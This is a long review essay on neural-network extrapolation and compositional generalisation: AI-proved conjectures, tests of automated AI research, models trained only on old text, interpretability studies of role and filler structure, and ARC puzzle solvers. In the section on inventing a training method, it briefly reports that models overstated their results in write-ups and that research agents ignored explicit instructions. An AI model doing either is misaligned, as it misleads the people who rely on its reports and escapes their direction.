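If no one has solved a problem, its solution cannot be in the training data. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that an internal OpenAI model had disproved the conjecture, and that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

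By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had disproved the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture concerns functions that use only polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. According to the conjecture, if a certain determinant, calculated from the function's slopes, is the same non-zero number everywhere, then another set of polynomials can always reverse the function. The counterexample shows that this is false for lists of three or more numbers. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample takes very little time to verify, but that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it.

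Solutions to famous problems followed. Humphries (2026), in *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery*, lists a September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, and two results from November: a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, and a solution to VP versus VNP, about which polynomials are hard to compute. The proof checker Lean accepts the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but human experts still did not understand it in late November.

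These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that language models only match parts of a problem to solutions in their training data, unless the parts are so small and can be joined so flexibly that matching amounts to reasoning. But they do not fit neatly under the formal definition of extrapolation, which is about unfamiliar inputs. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis must occur thousands of times in the training data, so the input was familiar and only the right output was new. A proof also consists of many steps that each apply a known rule, so the achievement is closest to compositional and length generalisation, on a far larger scale than in SCAN.

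Search and checking make it harder to compare a model with a network that gives a single answer. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a correct proof will nearly always fail on a single attempt, but with 5,000 independent attempts and a reliable checker, it has a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once. The grammar-writing model of Nye and colleagues used the same principle on SCAN. The model must still make the right answer reasonably likely, since no feasible amount of search would find an answer with a chance of one in 10³⁰. Tao's comment about brute force suggests that Fable's contribution to the Jacobian result also came from search and checking.

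*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives a theoretical account of how discovery and error are connected. It defines a discovery as a true statement that was absent from training, and shows that under an earlier theory of why language models produce falsehoods, they would have almost no chance of making discoveries. The paper then revises the theory by assuming a small "frontier" of plausible conjectures, some true and some false, surrounded by a much larger number of falsehoods. A model can give only so much probability to the true conjectures relative to the false ones, so a model that makes discoveries will also make mistakes. In mathematics, a proof checker can discard the mistakes, so the main drawback of exploring is the computing time it takes.

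*The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) proposes a more sceptical theory, in which a model's knowledge is strictly confined within a boundary set by its training data and their dates. This is reasonable for facts that someone has to observe, such as the result of an experiment. But the boundary does not prevent a model from proving a theorem, because the axioms and definitions are already inside it.

Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that models have mastered induction, or finding patterns in data, and are quickly mastering deduction, but have no mechanism for abduction, which means coming up with a new hypothesis that would explain the facts. The main example is general relativity, which Einstein developed with few observations to guide him. Proofs of existing conjectures do not refute Zahavy's argument, because a person had already chosen the question and stated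 a possible answer. However, finding the Jacobian counterexample required proposing something new, not just deducing it from the conjecture.

### Inventing a training method

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested whether models could come up with a new idea in AI research. It asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had not seen. Both could run experiments costing thousands of dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but the problem was not new to them because they had already been exposed to the human method.

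*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in July 2026, has a similar design. Agents received the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on them. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors judged that they made no substantial progress on the questions. The same researchers add in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that the agents ignored explicit instructions about how long to explore and how often to seek reviews.

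One explanation for the contrast with mathematics is the quality of the feedback. The historian Benjamin Breen, who has used recent models on open historical questions, thinks the most important factor is whether someone can clearly prove or disprove a proposed solution. In *AI labs need to start funding historical research* (2026), he also lists digitised data and a set of problems that experts have already identified. Lean can check a finished formal proof definitively, whereas each test of a training method is a slow, expensive experiment with a noisy result. Open-ended research often has no agreed measure of success.

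These are small samples, with one training method in the first case and two papers in the second. The human method was also a success picked in hindsight from the many ideas researchers try, so a model that falls short of it may still do as well as a typical researcher with the same budget. Still, the tests show that models able to settle old conjectures could not yet reliably invent methods.

### Could a model from 1930 invent the transistor?

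*The Extrapolation Problem*, an essay from the time of GPT-3, argues that more data only widen the region in which a neural network can interpolate, and that the methods of the time would never let it go further. This forecast would be wrong if a GPT model could design a transistor from texts written in 1930 or earlier. The essay points out that the necessary physics was known by then, so the rest would be "just" logic and mathematics, and it predicts that GPT models will be "forever incapable" of these.

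Some readers objected in the comments that a large enough network can approximate any function, including one that takes partial data and returns the right continuation. Others replied, correctly, that the approximation theorems apply only to a bounded region and do not determine which continuation a network will produce. But the first group had identified a real possibility, which Ord calls learning to generalise.

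Several groups have trained language models only on text from before a fixed date. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents models trained on Polish text from before 1918 and surveys other such models. These include Ranke-4B, with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946, and ChronoGPT, which has a version for every year from 1999 to 2024 so that financial forecasters can use one trained only on text from before the period they are forecasting. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) introduces TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters.

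Talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters trained on English text from before 1931, has the cutoff closest to the forecast. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) tested it on Python programming, which is certain to be new to it because it has read nothing about digital computers. The prompt contained a few example programs, and the model had 100 attempts at each problem. It solved far fewer problems than a model of the same design trained on the modern web, and every correct answer was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, the model was given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Results improved slowly but steadily with scale. Talkie is small by current standards, so its modest score is weak evidence of what a frontier-sized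 model with the same cutoff could do.

Keeping later text out of the training data is difficult because old books can have modern introductions and library records can contain wrong dates. Talkie can reproduce some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations, although Levine and colleagues had filtered its training data for anachronisms. They also used modern Claude models to train it for conversation, which could introduce further modern influence.

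Levine and colleagues propose testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 or Alan Turing's 1936 theory of computing machines, but they published no such result with talkie. The transistor would be a poor choice because talkie's training data include patents, and it might reproduce a correct design from memory. The essay mentions that someone had proposed a field-effect transistor in 1926, and the United States granted Julius Lilienfeld a patent for one in January 1930. A fair test needs an invention with no published forerunner, and a search of the training data to confirm that there is none.

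The forecast is therefore still untested, but the reason given for it, that GPT models would never be able to do the logic and mathematics, has not held up. By the end of 2026, OpenAI's models had settled problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

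## Since 2023: whether ordinary networks form symbol-like structure unaided

Large language models are transformers, which have no relational bottleneck and no built-in rule for attaching a word to a role. If they learn such structure in training, there is less reason to design networks around it. Smolensky showed in 1990 that a network could use tensor products to represent who did what to whom, but not that training would produce such a representation. Test scores cannot show whether it does, because networks can reach the same answers in different ways. Researchers have therefore looked for representations of roles and fillers inside trained networks, then altered them to see whether the output changed accordingly.

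### Replacing a network's vectors with a formula

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, use a method called DISCOVER. It tests whether a formula made of roles and fillers can stand in for the vectors a network computes. Their first example is a recurrent network that reverses lists of letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. Its encoder passes a single vector, E, to its decoder. The method has four steps:

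1. Train the network in the ordinary way, then leave it unchanged.
2. Choose the fillers and roles. Here the fillers are letters, and a role could be a position counted from the left.
3. Fit the formula W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b to the network's vectors. Gradient descent finds a vector for every filler and role, along with W and b, which convert the sum of tensor products into a vector of the right size. The goal is to come as close as possible to E.
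4. Give the decoder the formula's vector instead of E, and count how often the whole answer is still right.

The formula restricts how the vectors can relate to one another. If roles are positions from the left, for example, the vector for Q M Z, minus the vector for Q S, plus the vector for V S, must equal the vector for V M Z. Nothing forces a network to satisfy such equations, and these roles fit the reversing network poorly. But when each role combined the position from the left with the position from the right, the decoder was right at least 99.98% of the time in all ten copies of the network.

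McCoy and colleagues repeated the test with MLPs, recurrent networks and two kinds of transformer, each trained to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. With two-way positions as roles, average accuracy was above 99% in 11 of the 12 combinations of network and task and 97.3% in the other. Defining each letter's role by its two neighbours worked less well, even though it gives 729 roles instead of 21, so the number of adjustable values does not explain the high accuracy. Giving every letter the same role, which discards their order, worked badly except in networks trained to put letters in alphabetical order, where the original order is irrelevant.

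### Seven language models

A language model computes a vector at every layer for each token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark). McCoy and colleagues took the vector for the full stop at the end of a sentence in seven open models. They trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the sentence from this vector, then gave the decoder the formula's vector instead. For sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", with subject, verb and object as the roles, the decoder made no errors with either vector.

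For sentences with more varied grammar, the decoder did better with the formula's vectors than with the models' own, the only ones it had trained on. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, it reconstructed 96% of sentences from the formula's vectors and 71% from the model's. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model's vectors contain a noisy version of the structure that the formula expresses cleanly. The formula also has the advantage of starting from the actual words and positions, so it can restore details that the model's vectors have lost.

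A separate decoder cannot show that the language model itself uses the structure. McCoy and colleagues therefore tested this in GPT-OSS on six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, short Python programs and three kinds of grammatical change, such as turning an active sentence into a passive one. They replaced the model's vectors for each problem, at every layer, with vectors from the formula, then let the model answer. On every task, its average accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of normal. Getting this result required roles specific to each task, such as "adjective describing the object", and each token's vector had to represent the earlier tokens too. The researchers could choose these roles only because they already understood the tasks.

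### Moving a word to another role

Because the formula is a sum, researchers can subtract one binding from a network's vectors and add another. For the sentence "The economists stopped the polite tourists", for example, subtracting the term for "polite" as the object's adjective and adding the term for "polite" as the subject's adjective should make GPT-OSS respond as if the economists were polite.

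| Edit | How often the output changed as intended |
|---|---|
| Swap two numbers in an arithmetic problem | 97.8% |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from object to subject | 98.0% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from object to subject | 89.2% |
| Move a relative clause from object to subject | 95.8% |

The average over 31 kinds of edit was 90.3%. Editing a word's own vector was usually enough to replace it with another word. Moving a word to a new role worked much less well unless the researchers also edited the vectors of other tokens, which suggests that the model spreads information about structure across the sentence.

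The edits do not show whether the network builds "polite as the subject's adjective" from two reusable parts or stores it as a single unit. Fodor and Pylyshyn had raised the same problem with units such as cats-as-agent. To test this, McCoy and colleagues withheld some pairs when they fitted the formula. In one case, they withheld every example with the letter C in third place. The formula then had to derive that pair from C in other places and other letters in third place, which is possible only if the network combines letters and places in a regular way. The formula failed on models that the researchers had deliberately built without such regularity.

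If a list contains n withheld pairs and the network has no such regularity, the best anyone can do is put the n leftover letters in the n empty places at random, which is right with probability 1/n!, or one in six for three pairs. With several withheld pairs, the formula clearly beat this baseline for the full stops of all seven language models, for GPT-OSS on every task except arithmetic, and for all the small networks except the standard transformers that interleaved letters.

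The networks had trained in the usual way, so only the formula lacked these pairs. The test therefore shows that a network's vectors are regular, but not that the network can handle combinations missing from its own training.

### Attention heads that handle variables

DISCOVER describes the vectors but not how a network computes or uses them. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, traced the steps on a written version of the infant experiment. Each prompt contains two sequences of random tokens that follow an ABA or ABB pattern, then a third sequence without its last token. Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters, completed 95% of them correctly. Yang and colleagues found three kinds of attention head at work:

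1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the tokens within each example. If the third matches the first, they mark it as an A, whatever the token is.
2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads use the marks in the finished examples to predict that the next item is an A.
3. In later layers, retrieval heads look up which token is the A in the unfinished example, and the model outputs it.

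The first kind does roughly what Altabaa and colleagues had built into the Abstractor, but here it developed through training.

To test whether these heads cause the answer, the researchers copied activity from one prompt into another. Suppose an example reads "dog cat dog" in one prompt and "cat dog dog" in the other. Both end in "dog", but the last "dog" is an A in the first and a B in the second. If a head represents the role, copying its output at that word from the second prompt to the first should push the model towards the ABB answer. The score for each head is

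(new − old) after copying − (new − old) before copying,

where "new" is the strength of the model's preference for the ABB answer and "old" is the strength of its preference for the ABA answer. If the old answer led by 3 before copying and the new one leads by 1 afterwards, the score is 1 − (−3) = 4. Relatively few heads had a significant effect, and they were in the expected layers.

Yang and colleagues then switched heads off, starting with the highest scores, and the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. When they instead switched off low-scoring heads from the same layers, the probability reached zero only after nearly all the heads in the model were off. This shows that the model needs the high-scoring heads, whereas the copying experiment showed only that they can change the answer.

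The outputs of the first two kinds of head also contained traces of the particular tokens. But a simple classifier trained to distinguish ABA from ABB on one set of tokens was over 98% accurate on a completely different set. All nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families had the three kinds of head. The four GPT-2 models did poorly on the task and showed no robust evidence of the first kind.

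The models had a trained vector for each of these random tokens, so the experiment tests new combinations of familiar tokens. A word with no trained vector of its own, such as "blicket", would be a harder test.

### Varied data or the right architecture?

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on the same two patterns. They averaged each network's activity at the end of ABA examples and, separately, at the end of ABB examples. In a new prompt, they subtracted one average and added the other. The flip rate is the share of prompts in which this changed the answer to the one the other rule would give.

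The flip rate depended heavily on the variety of the training data. It was 5% with a vocabulary of 100 tokens and close to 100% with 500 or more. With 100 tokens, increasing the number of rules from two to ten raised it from 5% to 95%. Architecture mattered much less. With 10,000 tokens, an MLP without attention reached 100% in all five runs, although it needed about twice as many training steps as a transformer.

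Unlike the MLPs Marcus criticised, this one uses the same vector for a token in every position, in both input and output, so what it learns about a token in one place is available in others. The result shows that attention is unnecessary, but leaves open whether a network must share vectors in some way.

One test measured extrapolation directly by reversing the roles tokens had in training, where half occurred only as A and half only as B. All the networks were almost perfect on familiar prompts, but with the roles reversed, those with 100 tokens failed and those with much larger vocabularies succeeded. Sufficiently varied data can therefore lead an ordinary network to put items in roles they never had in training, at least for two simple rules. The transformers developed only the first of the three kinds of head that Yang and colleagues had found, and they applied the rule in a different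 way, so large language models may depend on other factors too.

### Regular vectors, irregular behaviour

If ordinary networks represent roles and fillers so regularly, their poor results on SCAN and COGS are puzzling. A network with separable parts for "hedgehog" and "object" should handle "hedgehog" as an object even if the word appeared only as a subject in training. McCoy and colleagues raise this problem themselves and suggest that a network may develop regular vectors only for the combinations in its training data.

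McCoy and colleagues illustrate the idea with word2vec, an early system that stores one vector for each word. Its vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", came out close to its vector for "queen". But the system is only a lookup table, and the vector for "queen" fitted the pattern because the system was trained on sentences containing that word. If the word had been missing from the training text, its vector would not have fitted. McCoy and colleagues offer this as a thought experiment, and note that later work questioned the original result. They have not shown that the same thing happens in larger networks.

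One could test this explanation by training a network on sentences in which "hedgehog" is never an object, computing the missing vector from the formula and giving it to the decoder. If the decoder then answered correctly, the failure would be in the encoder, as the explanation implies. If it didn't, later stages of the network would also be unable to use the new combination.

Models may also fail because the right mechanism exists but is too weak to determine the answer. Wessel, in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit*, found the three stages of abstraction, induction and retrieval in three model families well before the models became accurate. Copying in activity from prompts with more examples raised accuracy on one-example prompts from 17% to 88%. A weak mechanism could explain some failures on rules a model has partly learned, but not failures on combinations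 for which training produced no usable vector.

### Are the symbols real?

Yang and colleagues think their results partly vindicate both sides of the old dispute. Networks can learn abstract reasoning without built-in symbols, but apparently only by developing symbol processing of their own. McCoy and colleagues defend limitivism, Smolensky's 1988 proposal that networks approximate symbol systems without fully becoming them. As evidence, they note that their edits worked 90.3% of the time, whereas in a true symbol system such edits would always work. In *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language*, Boleda (2025) likewise argues that language models combine the two traditions.

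Griffiths and colleagues, who include McCoy and Webb, distinguish the problem a mind solves from the process it uses. Grammar and logic may describe the problem well even if the process only approximates them. They argue that because networks now show much of the behaviour that once seemed to require symbols, such behaviour is no longer good evidence that human thought uses symbols. Better evidence could come from learning how networks produce this behaviour, as DISCOVER and the studies of attention heads try to do. Griffiths and colleagues also emphasise that networks learn from language, computer code and mathematics, which are all products of symbolic systems. Symbol-like structure that is not built into the architecture may therefore owe a great deal to the training data.

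None of this guarantees that a network will follow the rule on unfamiliar inputs. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) propose that a network implements an algorithm if changes to its internal states have the same effects as the matching changes to the algorithm. The copying and editing experiments test for this, but only on the inputs the researchers choose.

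A small network adapted from one of their examples shows why that matters. It receives two pairs of numbers, each 0 or 1, and should answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. It computes the difference within each pair, d₁ and d₂, and then

y = max(0, |d₁ − d₂| − 0.99 × (d₁ + d₂)),

answering "yes" when y is 0. This is right for all 16 possible inputs. Replacing d₁ with its value from another input also changes the answer exactly as the rule requires. But if the pairs are (0, 1000) and (0, 1), neither matches, so the answer should be "yes". The network instead gets y = 999 − 990.99 = 8.01 and answers "no". No experiment restricted to 0s and 1s would have revealed the problem.

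The arithmetic problems given to GPT-OSS contained only whole numbers from −9 to 9, so the successful edits do not show that the same structure would produce correct answers with numbers in the thousands. Mechanisms found in language models can also fail after much smaller changes. Griffiths and colleagues describe a group of attention heads that completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". This group stops working after small changes to the sentence's grammar.

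## Since 2024: systems that write and run programs, tested on ARC puzzles

Researchers can only confirm that a mechanism inside a network works for the inputs they have tested, but anyone can read a written rule and work out which inputs it applies to. A system that finds the right rule and runs it can handle any of those inputs, however unfamiliar, so the hard part is finding the rule. Since 2024, large language models that write programs have become much better at finding such rules. The best-known test of this ability is ARC, a set of visual puzzles.

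### The grandparent rule

The standard example is a rule about families:

if Parent(X, Y) and Parent(Y, Z), then Grandparent(X, Z), for all X, Y and Z.

X, Y and Z are variables, so the rule isn't about any particular person. If David is a parent of Eve and Eve is a parent of Frank, a program that runs the rule concludes that David is Frank's grandparent, even if it learned the rule from a different family.

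Rocha and colleagues contrast this with networks that learn a separate vector for each person. Suppose each vector is a single number, and training puts Alice at 0, her child Bob at 1 and Bob's child Charlie at 2. "Parent of" is then a step of 1 and "grandparent of" a step of 2. David, Eve and Frank have no positions, so the network cannot apply either step to them without retraining on facts about their family.

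An explicit rule need not consist of words or logical symbols. Let P(x, y) be 1 if x is a parent of y and 0 otherwise. Then x is a grandparent of z whenever

Σ_y P(x, y) × P(y, z) > 0,

because a term equals 1 only if y is both a child of x and a parent of z. This is matrix multiplication, the most common operation in neural networks, but none of its numbers comes from fitting a curve to examples. A new family requires extra rows and columns in the table P, but no further training.

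A system can still find the wrong rule. If every grandparent in the examples is a woman, the rule "X is a grandparent of Z if X is female and X is a parent of a parent of Z" fits every example but fails for every grandfather. Rocha and colleagues point out that such an error is the same every time and that anyone who reads the rule can see it, whereas a fitted approximation gets gradually worse, without warning, farther from its data. This makes errors easier to diagnose, but it doesn't help the system choose between rules that fit the examples equally well.

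### Searching for a rule

The number of possible rules grows quickly with the number of relations, variables and conditions. With one relation and three variables, there are nine possible conditions, such as Parent(X, Y), and 36 ways to choose two of them. With ten relations and five variables, there are about 159 million ways to choose four conditions.

One early response was to search by gradient descent. Differentiable inductive logic programming, which Richard Evans and Edward Grefenstette introduced in 2017, gives candidate rules adjustable weights and pushes them towards 0 or 1 during training. The system then writes out the selected rules and discards the network. According to Rocha and colleagues, a program it learned from the integers 0 to 6 worked on integers of any size.

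Neural Logic Machines (2019) solve problems with the trained network itself instead of extracting a rule from it. They apply the same small networks to every object, pair or larger group of objects, so they accept problems of any size. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) cites the system's success on sorting and graph problems larger than those in training.

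DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues introduced in 2020, shortens the search. It solves problems by writing programs, saves fragments that recur in its solutions as new operations, and trains a network to predict which operations a new problem needs. With 20 operations to choose from, there are 64 million possible six-step programs. If the saved fragments expand the list to 25 operations but shorten the solution to two steps, there are only 625 possible programs of that length.

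### ARC puzzles

The AI researcher François Chollet published the first ARC puzzles in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured input and output grids that all follow the same hidden rule. The solver then receives another input grid and has to produce its output. Because the rule changes from puzzle to puzzle, ARC tests solvers on new rules, the type of novelty that is hardest to fit into the formal definition of extrapolation.

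Here is a small puzzle of this kind, with numbers for colours and 0 for an empty cell.

| Grid | Top row | Middle row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1, input | 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 |
| Example 1, output | 0 0 1 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 |
| Example 2, input | 0 0 3 | 2 0 0 | 0 0 0 |
| Example 2, output | 3 0 0 | 0 0 2 | 0 0 0 |
| Test input | 5 5 0 | 0 4 0 | 0 0 6 |

At least three rules fit the first example: move each coloured cell two places to the right, rotate the grid a quarter turn clockwise, or reverse each row. The second example rules out the first two, because moving the 3 two places to the right would take it off the grid, and rotating the grid would put it in the bottom right corner. Reversing each row fits both examples, so the rows of the answer are 0 5 5, 0 4 0 and 6 0 0. Colours 4, 5 and 6 did not appear in the examples, but the rule still applies because it does not depend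 on colour.

People find real ARC puzzles fairly easy. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the original private test puzzles and together solved all of them. The harder second edition, ARC-AGI-2, contains only puzzles that at least two members of the public had solved, so people's perfect collective score on it partly reflects how the designers selected the puzzles.

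### Writing a program or predicting the grid

A network can attempt a puzzle by writing a program that turns each example input into its output and then running that program on the test input, or by predicting the output grid directly. ARC researchers call the first method induction and the second transduction.

Wen-Ding Li and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, trained one model to write programs and another to predict answers directly, using the same type of network and the same training puzzles. The models solved different puzzles. The program-writing model was better at precise calculations and at combining several ideas, while the direct-prediction model was better at fuzzier perceptual judgements, which are hard to express in code. The combined system used a program if one fitted all the examples and a direct prediction otherwise. It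 solved 56.75% of the public evaluation puzzles.

Programs have the advantage that a system can check them against the examples, as the model of Nye and colleagues did on SCAN. But a program can fit every example and still follow the wrong rule, as rotation would have done if the puzzle above had only one example. Li and colleagues found a false-positive rate of about 9%.

A model that predicts the output grid directly has no such check and must get every cell right. On the largest grids, which have 900 cells, a model with 99.9% accuracy on each cell would get the whole grid right only 41% of the time if its errors were independent.

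In *ARC Prize 2024*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) reported the same pattern in that year's public competition. Each approach alone reached about 40%, and the top scores came from combining them. The record on the private puzzles rose from 33% to 55.5% during the year, short of the 85% target.

### Small recursive models

In June 2025, the Singapore laboratory Sapient published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which scored 41% on the public puzzles of the first edition, ARC-AGI-1, with only 27 million parameters. Sapient attributed this score to a brain-inspired design in which a slow planning module and a fast working module alternate. The model predicts a grid, then determines whether to stop or run again to improve the prediction.

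ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, found that HRM scored 32% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* describes how the foundation's researchers then removed or replaced parts of the model one at a time.

- An ordinary transformer of the same size, with no special tuning, came within about five percentage points of the two-module design.
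- Allowing one round of improvement raised accuracy by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled it. The benefit came mostly during training: a model trained with up to 16 passes was over 15 points better even when it made a single pass at test time.
- Rotated, reflected and recoloured copies of the puzzles helped a great deal, but 300 copies per puzzle worked nearly as well as the 1,000 that Sapient had used.
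- Training on the example pairs of the 400 test puzzles alone, without 560 other puzzles, still gave 31%.

As the last result shows, the model does not read a puzzle's examples when it answers. It receives the input grid and a code that identifies the puzzle, and has to learn during training which rule belongs to which code. This is legitimate because the model never trains on the test answers, but it cannot attempt a puzzle whose examples were not in its training data. ARC Prize compares this training to writing a program that gradient descent stores in the network's weights.

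Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model dropped the hierarchy but kept the repeated improvement. With a single network of about 7 million parameters, it reached roughly 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, and its paper won ARC Prize's 2025 award for the best paper. The model also depends on puzzle codes. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that a blank or random code reduced its accuracy to zero, and that a vote among 1,000 answers to altered copies of each puzzle accounted for 10.75 points of its score. Despite the model's small size, training took more than 48 hours on four high-end processors, well over the competition's limit, according to *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025).

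### Scores on ARC-AGI-1, 2 and 3

General language models overtook these specialists within a year. A 2025 forum post, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, cited that score as one reason to doubt that human-level AI was very near. By July 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at 92.5%.

ARC Prize released a third edition, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. It consists of small turn-based games with no instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all of them, but the leading models scored between 0.2% and 0.3% at launch, according to a leaderboard reposted on Elektrine.

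The table shows how scores changed, in per cent.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | ARC-AGI-3, adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | 97.5 | 92.5 | 7.8 | – |
| GPT-6, September 2026 | 98.5 | 95.0 | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 98.5 | 93.8 | 79 | 97.7 |
| GPT-6.2, November 2026 | 98.5 | 95.8 | 70.3 | 100 |

The standard scores for November come from two articles the writer Zvi Mowshowitz published that month, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Which of the two newest models scores higher depends on the set-up.

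In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted set-up also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. OpenAI argued for these settings in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that a uniform set-up without provider-specific settings ensures a fair comparison. But ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

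ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, the top GPT-6 model, scored from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard set-up, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. In the adapted set-up, it scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning level. The adapted set-up supplies memory but no hints about the games, and people also remember what they were thinking a move ago. The adapted score is therefore good evidence that the whole system can work out unfamiliar games, while the standard score is better for comparing models under the same conditions.

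Astra also learned the games quickly. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play them, and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. In the adapted set-up, Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels. It did not succeed just by trying everything, which would have taken many more actions.

### Built-in structure or general models that write code?

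Much of the structure that researchers once built into networks now appears in the notes and programs that general models write. In one game, Astra invented a shorthand for its plans, with entries such as "retract10 to2" for changing the length of a coloured mechanism. When the testers let it run code, it wrote separate tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and moving patrols, and one that compared its predictions with what happened.

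Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called this "*extraordinarily* vindicating" after years of arguing that AI needs symbolic models of the world. He added that nobody yet knows how robust the ability is. The evidence partly supports him. In the standard set-up, Astra's notes are its only record of its earlier thinking, so its success must depend partly on them. In the adapted set-up, it also keeps hidden reasoning that outsiders cannot inspect, so its higher score may depend on something less symbolic. In both set-ups, a general model produced the symbols, which the classicists of 1988 did not expect of neural networks.

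The results also weaken Rocha and colleagues' complaint that a person always has to supply the right structure. People supplied the programming language and a huge amount of example code, but Astra worked out the rules of each game itself. But the games are a favourable case. ARC Prize notes that their rules are deterministic and their goals are fixed, so a wrong guess about a rule soon leads to a failed prediction.

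It is harder to say how new the puzzles were to these models. ARC Prize keeps its test puzzles offline, but it has to send them to companies' models during testing and says it cannot guarantee that they will stay private. Companies can also train models on large numbers of similar puzzles, as Li and colleagues did. Those models would then have learned to work out familiar kinds of rules, which is a narrower ability than working out any rule.

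High scores do not require a very large commercial model. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in the competition results of December 2026, Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, scored 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, up from a winning score of 24.03% a year earlier. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, and Chen came second. All the winning systems are open source and run offline, so their developers could not send the puzzles to a commercial model. According to ARC Prize, Tufa Labs had won an earlier stage with a small open language model that played each game by writing and running Python. Writing programs thus helps small models as well as large ones, although these entries, unlike Astra, came from teams that had prepared specifically for ARC.

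### Recognising symbols and reasoning with them

Neuro-symbolic systems combine a neural network with an explicit reasoning component. Their designers have often assumed that once the network recognises the right symbols in an image, the system can use those symbols in new combinations. Shahid and Rothe (2026), in *Grounding vs. Compositionality*, tested this assumption with images of number puzzles such as Sudoku.

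They used a Logic Tensor Network, which turns logical rules into arithmetic so that gradient descent can train it. Each statement has a degree of truth between 0 and 1, and "a and b" has the value max(0, a + b − 1), so combining statements with values of 0.9 and 0.8 gives 0.7. One version produced the whole solution in a single step. Another repeatedly adjusted its estimates for each cell to break fewer rules, then committed to likely digits. Both recognised about 95% of the digits in the training puzzles.

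| What was new in the test | One step | Repeated steps |
|---|---|---|
| Digits 5 to 9, after training on 0 to 4 | 4 of 50 solved | 31 of 50 solved |
| Arithmetic rules, after training on Sudoku | 22% | 52% |
| Hard puzzles, after training on easier ones | 4% | 36% |

Neither version could name the new digits, but the one with repeated steps represented them distinctly enough to tell when two were different, which Sudoku's rules require.

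Shahid and Rothe conclude that recognising symbols is necessary but not sufficient for compositional generalisation. Their results support the claim that it is not sufficient, since the one-step version recognised symbols accurately but still performed poorly. They call this version "grounding-only", but they trained it to produce finished solutions, which already requires some reasoning. The experiment therefore compares solving a puzzle in one step with solving it in many, and isolates recognition less cleanly than they suggest. A third version, which was given the correct symbols, satisfied the rules less well than the full system, scoring 0.45 against 0.76. Shahid and Rothe suggest that learning from uncertain images made the full system's reasoning more robust, but they did not test this explanation.

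### Logic networks that compare objects

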